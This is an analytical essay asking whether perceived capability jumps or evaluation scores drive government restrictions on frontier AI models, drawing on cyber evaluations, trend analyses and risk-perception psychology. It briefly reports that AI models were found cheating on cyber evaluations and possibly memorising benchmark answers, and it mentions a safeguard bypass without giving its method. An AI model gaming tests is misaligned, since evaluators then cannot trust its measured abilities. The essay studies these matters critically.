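# Do perceived capability jumps drive restrictions on frontier AI more than evaluation scores?

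## What the claim says and what would count against it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and governments now test some of them for dangerous abilities before the public can use them. In June 2026 the US government learned of one way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a frontier model made by Anthropic, and barred foreign nationals from using it and another Anthropic frontier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although it could find the same software flaws and had scored about as well on hacking tests as an early version of Mythos 5's predecessor.

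The point about the flaws comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic was not a neutral party. The point about hacking scores also needs a caveat. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organization Epoch AI, traces part of the confusion to there being two versions of that predecessor, Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was close to the early version, but the one Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was clearly stronger. This explains some of the puzzle but not all of it, because Anthropic says weaker models could reproduce everything in the report that prompted the order.

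The hypothesis is that governments restrict frontier models more in response to perceived capability jumps than to evaluation scores. A perceived capability jump is the impression that a model can do a new kind of thing, whether or not measurements show a break from the trend. The hypothesis may well be wrong, or may explain only some of what governments do.

### Evaluations and the people who run them

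A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and its result is a score, a success rate or a level. Developers run many of these tests on their own models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of its members' practice, describes three common approaches. The simplest is to run a new model on standard question sets and check whether it scores below a model the developer already considers safe. A more demanding approach starts with experts' judgment about what stops a novice from, say, making a biological weapon (laboratory skill is the usual example) and tests whether the model provides what the novice lacks. Developers can also simulate a long stretch of an attack, give only some participants the model, and measure how much more often those participants succeed. Many companies compare the result with a capability threshold,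 a level of measured ability at which company policy requires a set response, such as stronger safeguards.

The UK and US governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers take part voluntarily and often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

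CAISI was the body's name during the events of June, but it has since changed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September executive order required agencies to replace "AI" with "SI". NIST's page for the body now uses the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Two private organizations also matter. METR is a research nonprofit known for estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index, which it can use to estimate how many months a model is ahead of or behind the trend.

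The results differ considerably between evaluators. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI also tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to measure whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI also capped how much text the model could process per attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap.

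A time horizon takes a full sentence to state properly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a fixed processing limit, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

CAISI tends to report a model's abilities by comparing it with other models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* puts the hacking ability of that Chinese model, released in June 2026, level with that of Opus 4.6, released in February. NIST placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about 8 months behind the leading American models. But for a third, Kimi K3, NIST published a plain score of 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws.

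A score like "22 of 32 steps" is not enough for an official to decide whether to block a model. Someone must either decide in advance how to respond to such a score or make a judgment on the spot. This matters for the hypothesis because impressions can influence the decision most when no response has been set in advance.

### Jailbreaks and restrictions

The June order began with a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that its filters were blocking only as a precaution; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behavior. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other.

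If every model can be jailbroken, a jailbreak alone cannot explain why a government singles out a particular model. An official alarmed by a jailbreak must also believe that, without its safeguards, the model can do something other models can't. A baseline comparison tests this belief by checking whether older models or existing tools can already do what the new model did in the demonstration that caused the alarm.

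A restriction here is a government act, or a request a developer obeys, that blocks, delays or narrows access to a model. It can rest on a statute written to let an agency stop a release on stated grounds. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States should create such an agency because it has no trusted, standardized process for judging a model's risks. Anthropic also said in June that it wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe models.

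Without such a law, the Commerce Department used export controls, which require a license before a foreign person may receive certain goods or technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said this was the first known time the US had used its export control powers in this way. The legal basis is uncertain because, as Rasser notes, a foreigner who types a question to a model on American servers never receives the software, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported.

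Officials can also restrict a model through an informal request. If the developer complies, the request has the same effect as an order but leaves much less of a record, so any count of restrictions probably misses some. Outsiders also cannot check whether the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models ties particular scores to particular responses. The White House finalized the framework in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the text was still unpublished. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

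Finally, a developer can choose to hold a model back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the files that let anyone run the model, by two weeks while it strengthened its controls. This is a restriction in the everyday sense, but it falls outside the definition above unless officials asked for it. It is still relevant because a company that announces that its model is too dangerous to release may create the impression that officials then act on.

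### Attention, timing and severity

"Drive" is a vague word, and the hypothesis is easier to test once it comes apart into three:

- Impressions decide whether officials pay attention to a model.
- Impressions decide when officials act.
- Impressions decide how severe the measure is.

Most episodes will not help much with any of these, because a much stronger model usually both scores higher and causes more alarm. The informative cases are those in which a model scored high but alarmed nobody, or in which people were alarmed by something older models could already do.

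If the claim is right, senior officials should turn their attention to a model after a striking demonstration or announcement, and mostly overlook a model with equal scores and no such event. Evidence that every model above some measured level got the same scrutiny, whatever its publicity, would refute this. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations already count against a broad version of the claim, since government staff were examining models that the public had never heard of. The claim therefore has to be limited to the people with the power to restrict models, meaning cabinet secretaries, White House staff and their equivalents elsewhere. This is a real concession, but a reasonable one, because testers cannot block anything.

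If the hypothesis is right, officials should act within days of a vivid event and at no regular interval after the measurements. Testing this requires knowing when officials first had the relevant results. The hypothesis is supported if they had the results for weeks and acted only after a demonstration. It is weakened if restrictions cluster after new test results or at scheduled reviews, or if officials see an alarming demonstration but wait for test results before acting.

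Fast action after a demonstration is good evidence for the hypothesis only where a baseline comparison shows that the demonstration added little new information. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A bypass found after that testing is new information about the safeguards, even if it reveals nothing new about the model's abilities, and an official who acts on it quickly may be responding to that information rather than to an impression.

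If impressions determine how severe a restriction is, a frightening demonstration can lead officials to block a model completely even though its measured advantage is small, while a model with a larger advantage receives only a letter. The hypothesis fails on this point if harsher measures consistently go to models with larger measured gains over what is already available. It would also be weakened if officials promptly scaled back a measure after seeing a baseline comparison.

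Severity is easy to misjudge, though. The June order covered foreign nationals, but the shutdown became total because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Only the order itself is evidence about the officials. They may also have had no milder option. Rasser describes a government equipped only with "blunt tools", and such a government would use them on small problems as well as large ones. A fair test compares the measure officials chose with the others the law allowed.

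Alarm over a perceived capability jump could well prompt officials to examine a model, while evaluation scores determine how severely they restrict it. That pattern would leave the hypothesis mostly unsupported.

Some evidence will also be hard to classify. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step range, which is a measurement, but reading that a model is "the first ever to do it" affects people much as a demonstration does. An official who acted after comparing 22 steps with the previous best of 16 was responding to the score, while one who acted because of the word "first" was responding to the impression it made. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the official read and said at the time, which the public record often won't show.

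### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the jump was real. On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Officials who perceived a jump may have been correct, in which case their impression matches the measurements and "perceived" adds nothing to the explanation. If so, restrictions should fall on whichever models are furthest above the trend, including those released with little publicity.

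Politics and personal conflict are another possible explanation for the June order. Anthropic had wanted to restrict what the Pentagon could do with its models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A senior Pentagon official also publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see animosity as a factor in the order, though Rasser's argument does not depend on it. If animosity was the cause, the same finding about another company's model should lead to a milder response.

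Commercial rivalry could produce much the same pattern. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took it to the Treasury secretary. Amazon develops competing AI models, but it also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It therefore loses business in a shutdown, and its motives are less clear than a pure rival's would be. If rivalry is driving restrictions, the warnings that lead to them should come disproportionately from companies that stand to gain.

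Officials may also be responding to actual harm. If so, restrictions would follow attacks with identifiable victims, and demonstrations without victims would rarely lead to restrictions. There is little public evidence that this happened in June 2026. Anthropic said nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. But the company also said the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, so officials may have known of an incident they chose not to share.

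## How steady improvement comes to look like a jump

Officials who thought in 2026 that a model had leapt ahead may have been right. But people can also see a leap when ability has risen at its usual pace, in large part because the attacks that worry governments require a model to get many steps right in a row. The chance of completing the whole sequence rises far more abruptly than the chance of getting any one step right.

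### Why long chains magnify small gains

Suppose a model completes each step of an attack with probability p, and that its result on one step doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing all n steps is then pⁿ. The table shows this chance for 32 steps, along with the average number of steps completed if an attempt ends at the first failure, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts completes all 32.

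| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 | Chance that at least one of 10 attempts finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | over 99% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the model's failure rate falls from one step in 10 to one in 50. Steady improvement over a few releases could produce that change, yet finishing the attack goes from rare to slightly more likely than not. When the failure rate per step is small, halving it raises the chance of finishing to roughly its square root, so 3% becomes 19%, and 19% becomes 44%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts, shown in the last column, rises even earlier. It reaches 88% while the model still fails one step in 20, and a single success is enough for a tester to announce "the first model to finish".

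Real attacks don't fit these assumptions, and the resulting errors go in different directions. Steps differ in difficulty. A chain with 31 certain steps and one impossible step has an average success rate of 97% per step, but no model ever finishes it. If the next model learns to do the impossible step, the finishing rate goes from 0 to 100%. This would be a real new ability, though a narrow one. Attempts can differ too. If half of them go perfectly and the other half have a 90% chance at each step, the average success rate per step is still 95%, but the model finishes 52% of the time instead of 19%. A model can also retry a step it has failed, so p is the chance of getting past the step before the budget runs out. A bigger budget raises p at every step where retrying helps.

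Failures also cluster by task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If independent luck at each step decided the outcome, GPT-5 would have been inconsistent on far more of the tasks. So ten attempts at one simulated network are weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

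### Three completions out of ten

AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, so the table applies to it fairly directly. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. That gap looks much less dramatic than the gap in full completions, which Mythos Preview achieved in 3 in 10 attempts and Opus 4.6 in none.

Under the simple formula, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to passing each step about 95.3% of the time, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to about 97.6%. Mythos Preview would then fail half as often per step, which is a large gain for the two months between the models but still a difference of degree. The same figures predict about two finishes in ten for Opus 4.6 and between four and five for Mythos Preview. Both models did worse, possibly because some of the later steps are harder than average. But even with a 22%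 chance of finishing, Opus 4.6 would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. It also came close to finishing, reaching step 28 in its best attempt, according to *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical essay published a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The number of completed runs still matters, because an attacker who stalls at step 28 has not taken over the whole network. The network's defenders have good reason to care about the last four steps. An ability that grew gradually can start to matter suddenly. But the number of completed runs can't show that the model's underlying skill departed from its earlier trend.

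Ten attempts per model is also a very small sample. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally capable and exactly three of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten by chance. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, because it counts the partial progress in every attempt.

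Within a month AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both were well ahead of GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Opus 4.7 (48.6%). On The Last Ones, the two leading models each averaged around 22 steps, and GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that AISI thought hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, other developers' models should reach the same level without special effort, as GPT-5.5 apparently did.

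In AISI's April post, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level puzzles, higher than its later 68.6%. The older score isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 71.4%, which comes from the same comparison as the 68.6%, and using it would wrongly put Mythos Preview ahead.

The gap between 3 finishes and 2 is smaller still once the uncertainty is worked out. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to find which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a handful of attempts. If a model succeeds in a fraction r of n attempts, and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

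(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, this comes to 0.36 ± 0.25, or 11% to 60%. For 2 of 10, the range is 6% to 51%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so these results give no reason to rank one model above the other.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, and the results changed again. The table lists the versions separately. "Cooling Tower" is AISI's second simulated network, which tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

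| Model and version | The Last Ones, finished | 95% interval | Cooling Tower, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | none |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | none |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |

Even the newer version's 6 of 10 has an uncertainty range that overlaps with that of GPT-5.5's 3 of 10, although the Cooling Tower result is further evidence that the newer version was stronger. None of this was public in April. An official who concluded then that Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model could not have based that on three finishes in ten, and would have needed unpublished results or Anthropic's word.

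### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

AISI judges whether a model is ahead of trend using a trend line fitted to time horizons. Testers estimate a model's time horizon by running it on many tasks for which they know or can estimate how long a human expert would take. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50% or 80%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended, and METR notes that models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

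In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost 6. An official who still had the November estimate in mind would have seen a jump even in a model exactly on the February trend.

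It is hard to say how far above the line the two models were, because AISI's set of tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once the limit was removed. When a model solves every task, the test can't measure how far its ability exceeds the hardest tasks. The earlier trend is more certain, since leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI considered it unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

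The strongest public evidence of a break is Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, which puts the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* pools several of the same kinds of test and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its central estimate is that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead, and its optimistic estimate (90th percentile) is 2.6 months. Epoch AI's interval starts at 3 months, so the two ranges come close but don't overlap.

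The two analyses are much closer on GPT-5.5. The essay puts it 1.36 months ahead, and Epoch AI's interval is 1 to 5 months. If they disagreed mainly because of how they drew the trend line, they should disagree about GPT-5.5 as well, so the dispute must come largely from the results for Mythos Preview itself. There are two likely reasons for it.

One is the confusion between the early and April versions of the model. The essay came out before AISI published results for the newer checkpoint.

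The other reason is the choice of tests. The essay's best evidence against a big jump is CyberGym, which tests whether a model can write code that triggers a known software flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly what the trend predicted. The essay treats CyberGym as a test that still leaves room for higher scores, but Epoch AI suspects that it is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as the test allows. A much better model can't score much higher on a saturated test. Most of the lead in Epoch AI's index comes from harder tests, including ExploitBench and another newer one, ExploitGym.

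Epoch AI has the stronger case on building attacks from known flaws, because it had later results and tests that left more room for higher scores. But the interval of 3 to 13 months is too wide to show whether the lead was modest or extraordinary.

Epoch AI is much less sure about progress in finding flaws, which is a separate skill. It knew of no public test hard enough to measure that progress. It did have a count of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, its program for partners to secure important software. More spending on searches would turn up more flaws even if the models were no better at finding them.

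There is some evidence that earlier AI tools could already do much of this work. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that certain small open models could spot a number of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also found only one minor flaw, and raised four false alarms, in curl, a heavily audited code library that developers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms overall and in judging which flaws are serious. That saves defenders a lot of time, but it is a much smaller advance than the model's public image suggests. *How good is Mythos?* quotes the career-advice group 80,000 Hours calling it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". AISI's conclusion covered only small, weakly defended networks that the attacker could already reach.

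### One company's line and everyone's

People disagree in similar ways about the model's general ability. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier leading models. That line rises about 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points is roughly five months of progress. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above the same line.

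*How good is Mythos?* objects that the trend line includes only Anthropic's models. When a company catches up with a competitor in some area, its own chart shows what looks like a leap, even if the industry as a whole has barely advanced. In mathematics, for example, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on a 2026 US mathematical olympiad, which was far better than Anthropic's earlier models but only slightly better than the 95% that GPT-5.4 had scored in March. Using public results and models from all developers, the essay estimates that Mythos Preview was one to two months ahead of the trend in general ability, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the model could have been on trend.

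Later evidence makes it look less likely that a single leap in April accounts for all of the improvement. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it unusual access to internal data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the main result as ability on Anthropic's index rising about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

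Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at the same pace as before. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) That argument is hard to maintain when the models Anthropic had not released are included, because the points then look more like a steeper slope, about 1.9 times the old one.

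A steeper slope doesn't rule out a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replots the same data and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A few points on a chart aren't enough to settle which description is right. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion against it.

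It made some sense for officials to single out Mythos Preview if it was a one-off jump in capability. But if it was an early result of faster steady improvement, the models after it deserved as much attention, whether or not anyone announced them dramatically.

### Other ways to get an apparent jump

Holding a model back can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months. Someone who sees a new model every two months will find that each one handles tasks about 1.3 times as long as the last, but after an eight-month wait the factor is about 3.3. Announcing a model without releasing it also distorts trend charts. *How good is Mythos?* dated the other models by their public release, but had to date Mythos Preview by its announcement because it was not on general sale. This makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it would if it were dated by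 public release like the others.

Faulty tests can make steady progress look like a stall followed by a jump. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, hardly moved for almost a year. OpenAI's researchers explained the plateau in February 2026, when they found that at least 16.4% of the problems were defective. A model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which the essay puts ten months ahead of trend, so it must have passed more than half of the problems OpenAI considered defective. The essay suggests that the model may have memorized some of the answers. Anthropic denies that memorization is the main explanation for its improvement on this family of tests, but either way, the ten-month lead is poor evidence of a leap in skill.

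Testers can also produce an apparent jump by letting a model use more tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI ran its newest models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, while some older models had stopped at 10 million. Recent models benefit more from a larger budget, so raising the limit widens their lead over older ones. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that higher limits also change how fast the frontier appears to move. GPT-5.5 cost four to five times less per token than Mythos Preview, so comparing models at equal cost instead of equal tokens may change which one looks ahead.

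Cheating is a less obvious problem. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a new model is better at finding shortcuts through a test and the testers don't catch them, its score rises without a matching gain in the skill they meant to measure. For this reason, METR has people review and rescore suspicious attempts, which is part of why its measurements take at least one to two weeks.

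The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview shows the opposite danger, a real gain with no event to draw attention to it. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a network that no model had completed before, but it kept the same name and had no launch. AISI warned that notable jumps don't always require a new model release. If impressions rather than measurements drive restrictions, we would expect officials to overlook gains like this one.

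Even the unit on the chart can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model moving through the easier range appears to improve sharply after only a small gain in ability. This is a reason to distrust some of the steep climbs earlier in the chart, but it can't explain Mythos Preview, which was already well past that range.

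### The pace in late 2026

METR's chart itself caused alarm. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI skeptic Marcus describes social media filling with panic over the result. He objects that the chart covers software work, that success half the time is a low bar, and that there was still plenty of room for improvement at success rates of 80% or 95%.

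These points about what the chart measures are fair, but they are weaker evidence that the alarm was misplaced. AISI uses the 80% standard for hacking, and Mythos Preview had reached the limit of the available tasks there too. A hacker who can try many times may also accept a tool that works half the time, while a company shipping software to customers probably wouldn't.

METR has since built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. This is faster than AISI's 4.7 months, but the two figures come from different tasks and success rates, so the difference doesn't show that hacking ability in particular has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*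 also finds a clear acceleration, beginning around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the speedup may be smaller in fields where answers are harder to check automatically than in programming and mathematics.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human timings were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter.

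Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own AI use. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An official who takes "27 hours" to be what a model can do in an ordinary office would be badly misled.

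A doubling time of 3.6 months means task lengths grow about tenfold in a year. An official who last looked at a model six months ago would find its successor handling tasks about three times as long, even if progress had stayed exactly on trend.

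## How dread and feeling shape judgments of risk

An official who believes a model's capabilities have jumped then judges how dangerous the jump is. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, mostly by asking the public about hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and cars. They found that people's sense of a risk depends on much more than how many deaths it causes, and that feelings about the hazard explain a good part of the gap between the two.

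### Why some hazards frighten people more than others

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out how much risk a society accepts. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly instead. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organization, and their spouses. Each considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to handguns. Some rated the risks, giving 10 to the safest item and scoring the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky as the safest. Others rated benefits in the same way.

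All participants then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Under the instructions, an unacceptable risk called for serious action, such as a law restricting the activity, so this question was close to asking about regulation. Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well scientists understand it, how well the people exposed understand it, whether people can control it through skill, how new it is, whether it kills many people together, whether it causes gut-level dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

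Ratings on the nine scales overlapped heavily. For example, participants tended to see new hazards as poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many overlapping measures, reduced the scales to two dimensions that accounted for about 80% of the variation. Psychologists now usually call them dread and unknown risk. Dreaded hazards seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and involuntary, while unknown ones seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. The division was less clear in the 1978 data, where the dread scale was related almost as strongly to one dimension (0.60) as to the other (0.67).

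People tended to rate hazards as riskier when they dreaded them more (a correlation of 0.64). They also tended to want more safety for hazards they rated as riskier, with a correlation of 0.75 among people who had rated benefits first and 0.66 among those who had rated risks first. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which drew on studies of many more hazards, reported that the more dread a hazard causes, the more people want strict regulation to reduce the risk. Experts' ratings, by contrast, followed expected yearly deaths quite closely. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it 20th.

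The evidence linking perceived risk to a wish for regulation is weaker than the evidence for the two dimensions. For *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The order of the hazards had hardly changed in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk), and dread accounted for 37% of the variation, up from 21%. But perceived risk was no longer clearly related to the wish for more safety. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average considered the current level of risk about right.

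I would not give that reversal much weight, because the measure of desired safety looks unreliable. By that measure, skiing would have to become 7 to 12 times safer to be acceptable, although participants rated it less risky than the average item. A few extreme answers may have distorted the results. Still, the handgun result is a warning that people can think something is very dangerous without wanting the government to restrict it.

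Among equally dreaded hazards in the 2013 data, those that scored higher on the unknown dimension unexpectedly received lower risk ratings. If people judge AI the same way, the fear that a model is uncontrollable or could cause a catastrophe will raise perceived risk more than the fact that few people understand it.

Unfamiliarity may matter more after something goes wrong. Slovic argued in 1987 that people treat an accident partly as a signal of what may follow. A train crash can kill many people and change little, because people already know how trains fail. A small accident in a system that seems poorly understood, such as a nuclear reactor, can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning of something worse. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and lasting opposition to nuclear power.

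A jailbreak without victims can have the same effect. An official may care much less about the particular flaws a model found than about what the bypass implies for the next model. This is reasonable if such a jailbreak is more likely when a model is unusually dangerous than when it isn't, and a baseline comparison can help show whether that is the case.

### How a good or bad feeling changes both sides of the judgment

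An official deciding whether to restrict a model has to judge both its risks and its benefits, which are separate questions. Across real technologies, risks and benefits probably tend to rise together, since few societies tolerate something both dangerous and useless. But Alhakami and Slovic found that people who liked a technology rated its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the opposite.

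In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something from one overall good or bad feeling about it. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic ("affect" means feeling). It saves effort, so people should rely on it more when they have less time to think.

To test this, they had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half could take as long as they liked. The others saw a clock count down 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered. After removing two extreme items (cigarettes and solar power), the researchers calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, which is negative when items rated riskier tend to be rated less beneficial. The average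 was −0.45 with the clock and −0.33 without it.

That difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence. It was only borderline significant on a one-sided test, and on the more usual two-sided test chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. A comparison across students for each item was clearer, with the correlation more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. The time pressure was also very mild, since students with the clock took about 4.4 seconds per rating and students without it took about 5.5. It is hard to conclude much from this about an official who has a weekend to decide.

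In the second, more informative experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each student's texts covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text hadn't mentioned benefits. Texts that described high benefits without mentioning safety also lowered the judged risk of all three technologies.

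This tendency had many individual exceptions. The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%. Texts describing low benefits also did not raise the judged risk of nuclear power or food preservatives.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The main result held, though, as in the original, hearing that a technology had few benefits didn't make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings caused the change. People might instead reason that a dangerous technology is probably not worth having, or that someone would have fixed the risks of a really useful one.

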